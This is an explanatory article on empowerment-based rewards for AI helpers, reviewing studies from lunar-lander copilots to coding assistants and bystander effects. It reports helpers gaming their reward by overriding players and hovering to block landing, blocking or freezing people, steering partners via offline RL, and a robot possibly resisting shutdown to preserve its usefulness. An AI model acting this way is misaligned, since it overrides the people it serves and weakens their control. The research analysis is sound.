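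*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example relevant to substitution, in which a robot can help someone along a blocked corridor by clearing a path or by carrying them. Clearing the path gives the person more places to walk to, while carrying them to a spot the robot has chosen does not. But a robot that carried the person wherever they pointed would also score well, because their gestures would then decide where they went, so the formula doesn't reward human effort as such.

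Rewarding the helper for a person's empowerment also seems to weaken its incentive to steer them, but doesn't remove it. In any given situation, a person's empowerment is the same whatever their goal, so the helper can't raise it by talking them into an easier goal. But over time the person's choices determine which situations they end up in, and some situations offer much more control than others, so a helper rewarded at every step can still gain by influencing those choices.

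Salge and Polani don't present empowerment as a complete ethics for robots. They point out that a short horizon misses long-term benefits, such as those of environmental laws that restrict what people may do now. The robot also needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, and the developer's choices in building that model determine which kinds of control count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI (2026)* starts from a different measure, a person's ability to attain a wide variety of goals.

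### Helping without guessing the goal

Du and colleagues add empowerment to whatever else the developer wants from the helper:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward might penalise collisions, for example, and c sets the weight on empowerment. The first test used a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but didn't know where the person wanted to go. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Other helpers inferred the goal from the person's movements.

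| Helper | Reached goal from corner | Average steps | Reached goal from centre | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers goal from two wrong candidates | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal from all spaces on the grid | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

The averages cover only the trials in which the person reached the goal. Goal inference failed when the helper put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the helper no new information, so neither made progress. The empowerment helper avoided this but was slower because it opened routes the person didn't need. When a developer can list the possible goals correctly, inferring the goal works better than empowerment.

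### A copilot for a lunar lander

Empowerment takes too long to calculate for a helper that learns alongside a real person, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute. From each state, their program simulated ten random continuations and measured how widely the final positions were spread, using their variance.

They tested this in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. A copilot, trained by reinforcement learning, saw the player's last 20 inputs and could override them, but it couldn't see the flags. It earned reward for a successful landing, and one version also earned the variance bonus with c set to 0.001.

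Twenty people practised for 25 games and then played 50 with each copilot, in varying order and without being told how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the one trained with the bonus. The copilot trained with the bonus had learned to slow and steady the lander. The ordinary copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the flags.

This is good evidence that the bonus makes a copilot more useful, but weaker evidence that it gives people more control. The random continuations show what the lander can do, not what the player's own inputs can make it do. Players said the bonus copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control of the side thrusters. They rated their control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The landing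 reward is also the same whether the player or the copilot flies. In simulations, a pilot that never touched the controls still landed 9.7% of the time with the bonus copilot.

Variance also counts chance outcomes as options. A machine that serves random drinks scores zero for empowerment, but its results vary as much as those of a machine whose buttons all work. NeurIPS's reviews of *AvE* (2020) include a similar example about a powered wheelchair. Its user almost certainly reaches the other side at a pedestrian crossing, while crossing through traffic could end in many ways, so a wheelchair that maximised variance might take the user through traffic. The researchers accepted that variance is a reliable substitute for empowerment only when chance has about the same effect everywhere.

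### The copilot that wouldn't land

When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and in some runs it prevented landing altogether. Unlike a landed craft, one in the air can still go to many places.

Whether hovering scores higher than landing depends on c, the weight on each bit. As an invented example, suppose a hovering lander can reach eight distinguishable positions, which gives 3 bits per step, while a landed craft has 0 bits. If landing earns 100 points and 200 steps remain, hovering until the end earns 3 × 200 × c, or 600c, which is more than landing earns when c exceeds one sixth. With more time left, an even smaller weight would be enough.

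The problem extends beyond the variance substitute. The researchers give the example of a goal inside a tunnel, which a person can reach only by giving up the freedom to move sideways. *The Geometry of Empowerment (2026)* maps empowerment on small grids and finds that it peaks at the centre of an open grid and, when there are walls, at the gaps in them, because an agent can quickly reach many other places from there. People usually pass through a doorway to get somewhere else, but a helper that maximises their empowerment at every step has a reason to keep them in it.

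A smaller weight protects the landing only because the copilot also has a separate reward for landing. Without that reward, nothing would offset the value of staying in the air. The method was meant for cases where the developer doesn't know what the person is trying to finish, and in those cases the developer can't write the separate reward.

A copilot can stop a landing by overriding the controls. A helper that talks could keep someone from choosing a career by persuading them that they aren't ready. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers worried that an overly aggressive assistant might change how a person behaves, and that whoever sets its aggressiveness could use it to manipulate that person. In the lander study, the copilot kept learning from people who were adapting to it, so a player who gave up steering would have changed what it learned. The study measured landings and opinions, but didn't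 test how people flew afterwards without a copilot.

### Rewarding another agent's choices

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid simulating the other agent's possible actions. Their helper watches another agent, the leader, and estimates how much choice it has in one of three ways:

- *discrete choice*, the number of states the leader can reach in a given number of steps
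- *entropic choice*, the entropy of the leader's state after that many steps, given how it tends to behave
- *immediate choice*, the entropy of the leader's next action

In a small grid, the leader wanted an apple behind a door that only the helper could hold open, by standing on a switch. The helper learned to do this when it had a long horizon and gave enough weight to later steps. In a second grid, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper with a short horizon stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have few choices in the corridor, but a helper with a longer horizon did not.

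Du and colleagues' method was also sensitive to the horizon. Across horizons from 1 to 12 steps, the assistant opened the door only at 2 to 5 and left the corridor clear only at 1 and 2. Only a horizon of 2 worked in both grids, and a developer who didn't know the leader's goal could not have identified it.

In larger tests, Franzmeyer and colleagues used only immediate choice, which takes much less computation. In one game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A leader waiting for its partner has few options, while a leader with a helpful partner can head for any of several apples. The leader's immediate choice averaged 19% of the maximum with a partner that moved at random and 55% with a cooperative one. A helper trained only to increase that choice got the leader about as many apples as a helper rewarded for apples.

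In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from its pursuers. Helpers rewarded for the leader's immediate choice protected it better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. The researchers suggest this was because captures give feedback only occasionally, while the leader's immediate choice changes at every step.

These results show that having more choice often goes with success, at least in games where being trapped is the main danger. The leaders' policies were fixed during these tests, so the helpers could change a leader's options but not its goals or knowledge.

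### Measuring the control a person uses

The maximum in the definition of empowerment is hard to calculate in a complicated environment, partly because it includes actions the person never takes. Myers and colleagues (2024) drop the maximum in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their *effective empowerment* is the information that a person's actions carry about later states, given how the person actually behaves. At each step they draw a future state at random, with nearer states more likely. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead that state tends to be. With γ at 0.9, it is ten steps ahead on average.

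To calculate this directly, the helper would need the probability of every possible future. The researchers train neural networks on a matching task instead. One network sees a situation, the helper's action and the person's action, and has to pick the future that really followed from a batch of others. A second does the same without seeing the person's action. The difference between their scores estimates

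log [P(future | situation, person's action) / P(future | situation)]

The helper's reward is this difference. Suppose a person turns left and later ends up in the kitchen. If 80% of people who turn left there end up in the kitchen, compared with 40% of people in general, turning left doubled the probability, and the reward for that step is 1 bit. If everyone ends up in the kitchen whichever way they turn, the reward is 0.

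Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well the person does by their own goals:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward

Here e is about 2.718, average reward lies between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. If β is 5 and effective empowerment is 1 in the formula's natural units, the average reward is at least 0.54.

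The proof depends on how much a person's actions reveal about their goal. When γ is very close to 1, the future state is so distant that one action hardly affects it. The actions still carry information about that state, because the person's goal influences both what they do and where they eventually end up. The proof shows that this information can't exceed what the actions reveal about the goal. The next step is to argue that actions reveal a goal only if the goal makes some actions worth more than others, and to link that difference to the reward.

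The theorem assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all states, that a person can eventually reach any state, and that γ is close enough to 1. Its guarantee applies to the average over all those goals, not to a particular goal such as landing. A landing that can't be undone also violates the second assumption. The theorem gives only a lower limit on reward, so a helper can raise effective empowerment, and with it that limit, while the person's actual reward falls.

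The experiments used simulated people. In Overcooked, a cooking game, a program that imitated human players prepared dishes while the helper moved ingredients around the kitchen. The table gives the average score in three kitchens.

| Helper | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises effective empowerment | 72.0 | 8.4 | 91.3 |
| Infers the person's reward | 60.3 | 6.0 | 39.2 |
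| Method of Du and colleagues | 36.7 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Acts at random | 59.4 | 6.0 | 69.3 |

The effective-empowerment helper did best in every kitchen. In the ring-shaped one, it learned to wait until the simulated person put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. The other trained helpers were weak baselines, since they mostly did no better than random movement. In the small kitchen, they did much worse than random, perhaps because a helper standing in the wrong place blocks the way.

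Myers and colleagues warn that the objective may conflict with what a person wants when their goal limits their options. For example, a family with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children for that reason. They also note that they assume both agents see the same states, so an assistant able to restrict what it observes might exploit the reward.

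### Could a helper gain by making people less decided?

Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the person's actions, because an action can't carry more information than the choice of action contains. A helper might therefore raise its reward by making the person's actions more varied. This is an inference from the definition, and none of the experiments above was designed to test it.

Suppose someone at the machine with four working buttons wants coffee. They press "coffee" 90% of the time and divide the other 10% equally among the other three buttons. Each button still gives its own drink, so their effective empowerment equals the entropy of their choices, which is 0.63 bits. If the helper covers the labels, the person presses buttons at random, and effective empowerment rises to the full 2 bits, although they get coffee only 25% of the time. Ordinary empowerment stays at 2 bits,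 so a helper rewarded for that would gain nothing by covering the labels.

The corridor experiment is the closest thing to direct evidence. At a horizon of one step, entropic choice equals immediate choice, the variety of the leader's actions. The helper kept the leader from its apple to maintain that variety. However, it behaved the same way when Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded it for the number of states the leader could reach, so variety of action isn't needed to explain the failure. In the apple game, more variety was associated with more apples, but that helper had no way to confuse the leader.

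A long horizon should reduce the problem when the effects of single actions fade over time. Someone who presses buttons at random reveals nothing about their goal, and the drink they got today is a poor predictor of where they will be next year. But at γ = 0.9, which Myers and colleagues used in their grid experiments, most of the reward comes from the near future, where a random press still matters.

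A developer could prevent this by calculating the information with a fixed probability for each action, whatever the person does. The helper would then gain nothing by covering the labels. But the developer would have to predict the results of actions the person rarely or never takes, and avoiding such predictions is one of the main reasons for using effective empowerment.

### Agents that empower themselves

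Until recently, researchers had mostly studied agents that maximise empowerment in small or simple environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in much larger environments. The method measures how many distinguishable skills an agent can carry out from a state. One policy practises the skills, and another learns to reach states from which many skills are possible.

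In Crafter, a survival game with many things to gather and build, the agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training it also built a shelter when enemies appeared at night, and it learned to dodge or kill them. It had no reward for staying alive, but dying would have left it with no empowerment. It unlocked seven or eight of the game's 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without a reward from the game.

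The agent learned different skills depending on which parts of the world the researchers counted. A simulated four-legged robot walked to the middle of its arena when all its movements counted, and to a football when only the ball's position counted. In Crafter, the researchers counted only the agent's possessions. If they had counted its health, they would also have rewarded the agent for learning to control its health, including by making itself less healthy. A developer who rewards a helper for a person's empowerment has to decide on that person's behalf which parts of the world count.

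These experiments separated gaining options from using them. The first policy walked to the ball and stayed there, and the researchers then switched to a skill that kicked it. Ji and colleagues describe this as accruing empowerment and then spending it. An agent that empowers itself but never uses its options wastes only its own opportunities. When a helper empowers a person, however, the person decides when to use those options, and the helper's reward may fall each time they do. This gave the lander's copilot a reason to interfere, while the agent in Crafter had nobody to interfere with.

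An agent that increases its own empowerment can also reduce other people's. Salge and Polani note that when one agent fully controls something, another has no control over it. A household robot that gathered tools and materials as the Crafter agent does might take them from the people it lives with. Rewarding the robot for one person's empowerment instead removes this conflict with that person, but not with bystanders.

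Rewarding a robot for a person's control over the future doesn't remove the robot's interest in its own survival. Salge and Polani expect that a robot maximising a person's empowerment over a long enough period would also keep itself working, since a broken robot can't help anyone. They regard this as desirable, but the same reasoning could give the robot a reason to resist being switched off if it expected the person to have fewer options without it.

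Finally, an agent that empowers itself can find out what it is able to do by trying. The Crafter agent practised for a billion steps. An assistant can't make a person practise that much, so it has to learn from what people have already done. This is easiest where people leave detailed records, as programmers do in their code.

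## A coding assistant trained to stop at decision points

Many code editors have an assistant that suggests text as a programmer types, and the programmer presses a key to accept it. After the programmer types only the first line of a function for finding duplicates in a list, the assistant may suggest the next twenty lines, which settle whether to sort the list or keep a table of earlier items. A programmer who wanted the other approach has to reject the suggestion or delete part of it, and one who accepts it for convenience has let the assistant make the choice.

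In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues argue that common training methods encourage assistants to finish tasks on their own when they should hand over important decisions. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part of a program and leave the rest to the programmer. The paper appeared in 2025 and later at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

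### Finding where to stop

The training data consists of finished programs. Empower turns each one into a training example as follows:

1. Cut the program at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each later token (a word or part of a word), given all the code before it.
3. Multiply these probabilities, starting at the cut, and keep the longest continuation whose product stays above 2^(−η), where η is a threshold in bits.
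4. Train the assistant to write that continuation when it sees the code before the cut.

With a threshold of 1 bit, the product of the token probabilities has to stay above 0.5. Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their product is 0.504, so the method keeps all three. A fourth token with a probability of 0.6 would bring the product down to 0.30, so the suggestion ends before it.

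Because the threshold applies to the whole suggestion, the assistant learns to stop near decisions but not exactly at them. If the token with a probability of 0.6 had come first, the method would have kept it. If every token had a probability of 0.95, the suggestion would end after thirteen tokens, even if none of them involved a real choice.

The assistant as it was before training estimates the probabilities. It sees the code but not the problem the code should solve, so a token counts as predictable only if the code so far makes it likely. At a strict threshold, the assistant would probably have written much the same text without training, and it mainly learns when to stop.

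### Why predictable text counts as little control

The argument for Empower uses effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about what comes later. For a programmer writing the next token, it is

effective empowerment = H(next token) − H(next token, once the later text is known)

Effective empowerment can't exceed the entropy H of the programmer's action, which here is the next token. If that token is easy to predict, the programmer gives up little control by letting the assistant write it.

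The method estimates this entropy from the token the programmer wrote, because calculating it exactly would require the probability of everything they might have written. The lower the probability the language model assigns to that token, the higher the estimate. Suppose a programmer would choose one option 90% of the time and another 10%. The entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 bits if they chose the common option and 3.32 bits if they chose the rare one. The estimate also assumes that the language model predicts this programmer well, which is less likely for someone with an unusual style. Ellis and colleagues call the approximation rough but say it works well for choosing where to stop.

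A more basic assumption is that information measures importance. Ellis and colleagues count only the text immediately after the token, including the token itself, so the second term is zero and every unpredictable token counts as control. Choosing an arbitrary variable name can then count as more control than choosing between two algorithms. A predictable token can also matter a lot. If 99 in 100 programmers would write "<" at some point and this program needs "<=", the choice carries less than a tenth of a bit, but the program fails if the assistant chooses wrong.

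### Tests with a simulated programmer

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on competition problems from LiveCodeBench, with a language model playing the programmer. The simulated programmer saw the problem, but the assistant saw only the code. In each of up to 50 rounds, the programmer accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own.

The researchers had trained the assistants on attempts at 4,138 other competition problems. The method is meant for human-written code, but the same language model that played the programmer had written these attempts, and the researchers kept the ones that failed. For comparison, they trained other assistants on the same attempts but with suggestions of a fixed length.

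The table gives the results for an assistant based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Google's Gemma-3-27B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B playing the programmer.

| Assistant | Problems solved (Gemma) | Suggestions accepted (Gemma) | Problems solved (Llama) | Suggestions accepted (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| Trained on the next 10 tokens | 6.2% | 26.8% | 10.4% | 25.7% |
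| Trained on the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 9.7% | 16.5% |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 15.6% | 53.7% |
| Untrained, any length | 6.4% | 38.3% | 17.0% | 29.7% |

The fixed-length assistants learned from the same code, so the large gap between them and Empower is good evidence that the stopping point matters. An assistant that must always write ten tokens has to guess even when the next token is a real choice. Empower also solved the most problems with two other assistant models, although with one of them its lead over an untrained assistant was only 21.8% to 19.8%, about the size of the margin of error.

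The 2025 abstract of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* gives an average improvement of 192% over an assistant trained by copying. In the detailed results, the improvement over training on the next 20 tokens ranges from 31% to 191%, depending on the models. The conference abstract omits the 192% figure.

The simulated Llama programmer accepted the untrained assistant's ten-token suggestions far more often than Empower's, but solved about half as many problems with them. To account for effort, Ellis and colleagues also used a score that is 0 for an incorrect program. For a correct one, it starts at 1 and falls with each token the programmer reads or writes, and a written token counts five times as much as a read one. A correct program that took 200 tokens of reading and 100 of writing scores 0.93. With the Gemma programmer, Empower averaged 0.15 on this score, and none of the alternatives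 in the table exceeded 0.06.

The researchers didn't include a simulated programmer working alone, so the results rank the assistants but don't show how much any of them helped. The limits on each round also restricted the programmer to writing at most 500 tokens itself, so accepting suggestions let it produce a longer program. A human programmer wouldn't need an assistant to do that.

### A study with eighteen people

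Eighteen people then each worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to simulate a player walking around a grid with lava squares. They spent 25 minutes without an assistant and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Empower and the other was the same Llama model without Empower's training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which during the sessions.

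| Measure | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference for Empower is fairly strong evidence for such a small study. If all 18 people had chosen by tossing a coin, there would have been a 1.5% chance of at least 14 picking Empower. The difference in relevance could easily be due to chance.

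The figures for acceptance and deletion are partly due to Empower suggesting less. Participants accepted about 17 of its suggestions each, compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text from the untrained assistant. The study didn't include an untrained assistant with equally short suggestions, so it can't separate the benefit of stopping in the right place from the benefit of stopping sooner.

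The assistant in this study also had a much looser threshold of 4 bits, which keeps any continuation with a probability above 6.25%. The simulated tests with Gemma used 0.32 bits, which requires a probability above 80%. A continuation can include three even choices between two options and still pass the 4-bit threshold, so this assistant had learned to make some decisions for the programmer. The researchers chose 4 bits because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it.

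### Why this training doesn't reward steering

Empower can't learn from its training to steer programmers, because the programs were finished before training began. If a suggestion would have led someone to drop a difficult feature, the training data contains no record of that effect, and the assistant gets no credit for it. It also can't gain by making people less decided, as a helper rewarded for effective empowerment might.

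This protection comes from the training procedure, not the idea of empowerment, since the assistants trained on the next 10 or 20 tokens had it too. Training the assistant with live programmers and rewarding it for their effective empowerment would bring the objective closer to the theory but remove the protection.

A system trained on fixed data, such as recordings, can still learn to influence people if it is rewarded for what happens later. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) recorded pairs of people playing the cooking game Overcooked, then trained an agent on the recordings with a new reward, which doubled if the agent's human partner delivered the soup.

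The agent learned to put a plate near its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup. No player in the recordings had influenced a partner this way, but some had put plates down and others had picked up nearby plates. The training method could combine these behaviors because it estimates how much reward eventually follows each action. In another experiment, where tomato soup was worth double, an agent learned to block its partner's way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes. When Hong and colleagues replaced the people with a program that always chose onions, this agent did no better than the others, which suggests its advantage came from influencing people.

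Both agents served the goal they were given, and passing someone a plate is harmless. But the same method could train an agent to influence people toward a bad goal. Empower avoids this because it trains the assistant to copy text and doesn't reward it for what a person does next.

Live feedback can still have an influence if a developer uses it to choose between trained assistants. The pilot study used people's preferences to choose a threshold, but it compared only a few, so there was little opportunity to select for steering. If a developer compared thousands of assistants by how much people liked them, the selection could favour one that steers, much as copying the most accurate recommenders did in Krueger and colleagues' simulation. Retraining on code that people wrote with the assistant would also weaken the protection, because the assistant would have influenced its own training data.

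Companies have reasons to use live feedback anyway. Cursor, which makes a code editor, handles over 400 million suggestion requests a day. It trains new versions of its model on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases them frequently throughout the day. Training on these choices gives the model an incentive to influence what people accept. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for acceptance, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters people keep.

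Copying also has a drawback. When GitHub developed a model that suggests edits, it found that training on good examples couldn't explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad, so it added reinforcement learning with an automatic grader. A grader that scores only the edit doesn't reward effects on the programmer, so a developer can use reinforcement learning and still keep some of the protection that copying provides.

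### Whether programs become more alike

An assistant that has no incentive to influence people can still make their code more typical. Empower's stopping rule adds to this risk because it can keep common choices in the training examples while cutting rare ones. Suppose 80% of programmers would sort the list of possible duplicates, 20% would use a table, and the first token reveals which. With a threshold of 1 bit, sorting uses 0.32 bits and stays in the example, but the table would use 2.32 bits, so the example ends before it. The assistant learns to suggest sorting or to stop, but never to suggest a table, which an assistant that copied everything would do a fifth of the time.

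A looser threshold of 4 bits could keep both options, but the assistant would then make the choice more often. Either way, the programmer can reject the suggestion. Nobody has measured whether people who use Empower write more typical code, so the evidence comes from other tools.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) cites studies in which people who wrote with suggestions produced shorter and more predictable texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 code submissions to competitions on Kaggle, a data science platform. After ChatGPT's release, submissions to the same competition became more alike in their wording but not in their approach.

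The wording converged most in variable names, argument names, and code for loading and plotting data. Calls to machine learning algorithms didn't converge. Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the AI, which fills in common defaults. An assistant that stopped in the right places would similarly make routine code more uniform while leaving the approach to the programmer. But the study relies partly on timing, and Kaggle rewards people for finding a better approach than their competitors.

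Evidence from larger projects is more reassuring. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived open-source projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Code became less similar in the Java projects, and similarity didn't change significantly in the Python ones. The projects' years of existing code may hide the effect of newer contributions.

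The risk seems greater when a model chooses the whole solution. Jangra and Muresan (2026) tested 24 models in *DivAlgo* and found that the models' programs captured only about 31% of the variety of algorithms in human solutions. The best method for encouraging variety raised that share to about 70%. Leaving the choice of algorithm to people preserves variety that the models wouldn't supply.

### Whether programmers kept control

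Most of the measures in the study of Empower show how much people liked the assistant, not whether they kept control of the design. Liking the assistant also isn't a reliable sign that it helped. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people solved programming tasks with one of seven models or no assistant. How often they accepted suggestions or copied code from the chat was related to how helpful they thought the model was, but not necessarily to how well they performed. Ellis and colleagues didn't report how many participants solved the problem or how long they took.

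Experienced programmers' preferences may be better evidence about control. The experienced developers observed or surveyed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) enjoyed working with coding agents but preferred to direct the work themselves. Such developers might prefer Empower because it leaves them in charge or because it interrupts them less, and the study can't distinguish the two.

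A more direct test would check what people can do with their program afterwards. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes a study in which 54 computer science students built a website with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that made them write the code themselves. The students then answered questions about their code and extended it without an agent. The researchers concluded that agents improve productivity but harm understanding. Researchers could also test control over the design by asking people to write down their plan before they start and checking whether the finished program follows it.

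Such tests would matter more if the method were used beyond autocomplete. Ellis and colleagues suggest that an assistant could automatically take actions that it can predict the person would take. In an editor, people can reject a wrong suggestion. Someone who approves 99 invoices out of 100 is predictable, but an assistant that approved invoices for them would remove their chance to reject the hundredth.

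## Assistants among many people

Most of the helpers so far had one person to help and nobody else to affect. In a shared office, a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager helps the manager but leaves colleagues with fewer rooms and times to choose from. The colleagues are *bystanders*, who share the environment but whose interests are not in the assistant's reward. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and measures how often an assistant that helps one person takes control away from another.

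### A bystander's loss of control

Yang and colleagues measure control by effective empowerment. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over a run, counting later steps slightly less, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant that acts at random. *Bystander disempowerment* is the total with the random assistant minus the total with the trained one. For example, if the totals are 12 bits with the random assistant and 9 bits with the trained one, bystander disempowerment is 3 bits.

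A check of outcomes could miss a person's loss of control over what happens to them. If a hospital robot always wheels a patient to the same pleasant room, the patient ends up somewhere good but can no longer affect where they go.

If the baseline is a random assistant rather than no assistant, a trained assistant can count as disempowering the bystander when it has only failed to help. For example, if a box traps the bystander in a corner, a random assistant will sometimes move the box, so a trained assistant that leaves it alone counts as disempowering the bystander.

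The paper also proves a sufficient condition for disempowerment. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with the reference assistant's behaviour, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the losses from its extra trade-offs exceed everything the bystander gains from the rest of its behaviour. For example, if it takes ten more trade-offs than the reference assistant and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.3 bits, the bystander loses at least 3 bits, which gains of 2 bits elsewhere can't offset. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, but it traces the harm to how often the assistant takes the chances its environment offers to help the user at the bystander's expense.

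### Four assistants in a small grid

To see how often this happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, and when either arrives, their goal moves. The program that generates the layouts puts some boxes next to the user and keeps the rest off the bystander's shortest path, so at the start the user, not the bystander, needs help.

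Each assistant trained on one of two rewards. The first was the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps. The second, goal inference, rewarded the assistant for acting on what it inferred to be the user's goal. Neither reward included the bystander. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander, out of 100 layouts per capability level.

| What the assistant can do | Empowerment reward | Goal inference |
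|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose effect on the bystander was as likely to be good as bad would score about 50%. The first two rows are close to that. The last row is much stronger evidence that the reward matters, because both assistants had the same abilities and faced the same layouts.

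Yang and colleagues suggest that under goal inference, the bystander's movements act as noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The empowerment reward doesn't favour freezing, because the program estimates this reward by simulating futures in which the bystander moves at random. The estimate therefore already allows for the bystander's movements, and the assistant gains little by stopping them.

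The low rate of 27% may therefore result more from this estimate than from the idea of empowerment. A program that predicted the bystander's real movements would account for the extra room the user has when the bystander is frozen, so it could reward the assistant for freezing them.

More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Under the empowerment reward, the rate of harm fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box instead of only adjacent ones. The researchers attribute this to the assistant having more ways to help the user, which made it less likely to pick one that hurt the bystander.

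In the layouts with the largest losses, one assistant that could only push stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run while the bystander repeatedly tried to reach it. Another arranged boxes into a narrow gap and stayed in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. The assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user. An assistant with the empowerment reward had no information about where the bystander wanted to go.

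The simulated bystanders never changed their behaviour in response. A real colleague who can't get a meeting room would complain or start booking earlier, which might reduce the harm or start a race to book rooms.

### Rewarding the assistant for both people

The obvious remedy is *joint empowerment*, which rewards the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts, where each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Compared with that assistant, one rewarded for joint empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the other 48%.

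When the researchers had the assistant give the user and the bystander equal weight, the user reached their goal significantly less often across the 106 layouts, and the bystander significantly more often. Whether that is a fault depends on whom the assistant should serve. The researchers leave this open and know of no correct weighting. The assistant also needs information about what each bystander can do, which becomes unrealistic as the number of bystanders grows.

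The paper's first version, *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), concludes more broadly that a reward independent of anyone's goal can seem aligned when there is one person and become misaligned when there are several.

A sum also allows one person to lose all control if another gains enough. Suppose the user and the bystander each have 1 bit of control, a choice between two things. If the assistant takes away the bystander's choice and raises the user to 4 bits, the sum rises from 2 to 4. To prevent this, the reward has to give more weight to a loss when the person losing control has little to begin with.

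### Counting the goals a person can attain

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a reward of this kind that covers everyone in the robot's model of the world. They revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which derives most of the formulas from explicit requirements. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement.

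The calculation starts from goals, where a goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The robot considers a wide range of goals without guessing which one the person has. For each goal, it estimates the chance that the person would attain it if they tried, discounted for delay. This requires a model of how people pursue goals, including their mistakes, their habits and what they expect others to do.

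The robot then combines these chances in three steps:

- individual power = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of attaining the goal)^ζ
- aggregate power = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2^(−ξ × individual power)
- long-term power = −log₂ of the expected sum, over the present and all future steps, of γ^(steps ahead) × 2^(−η × aggregate power)

The reliability parameter ζ is greater than 1, so one guaranteed success counts for more than two even chances of success. Heitzig and Potham favour a value of 2. The table shows the difference for the drinks machines used earlier to explain empowerment. The possible goals are the drinks, and the person presses the best button for each.

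| Machine | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power with ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, each giving its own drink | 2 | 2 |
| Two buttons, each giving its own drink | 1 | 1 |
| Two buttons, each tossing a coin between two drinks of its own | 1 | 0 |
| Always gives tea | 0 | 0 |
| Gives one of four drinks at random | 0 | −2 |

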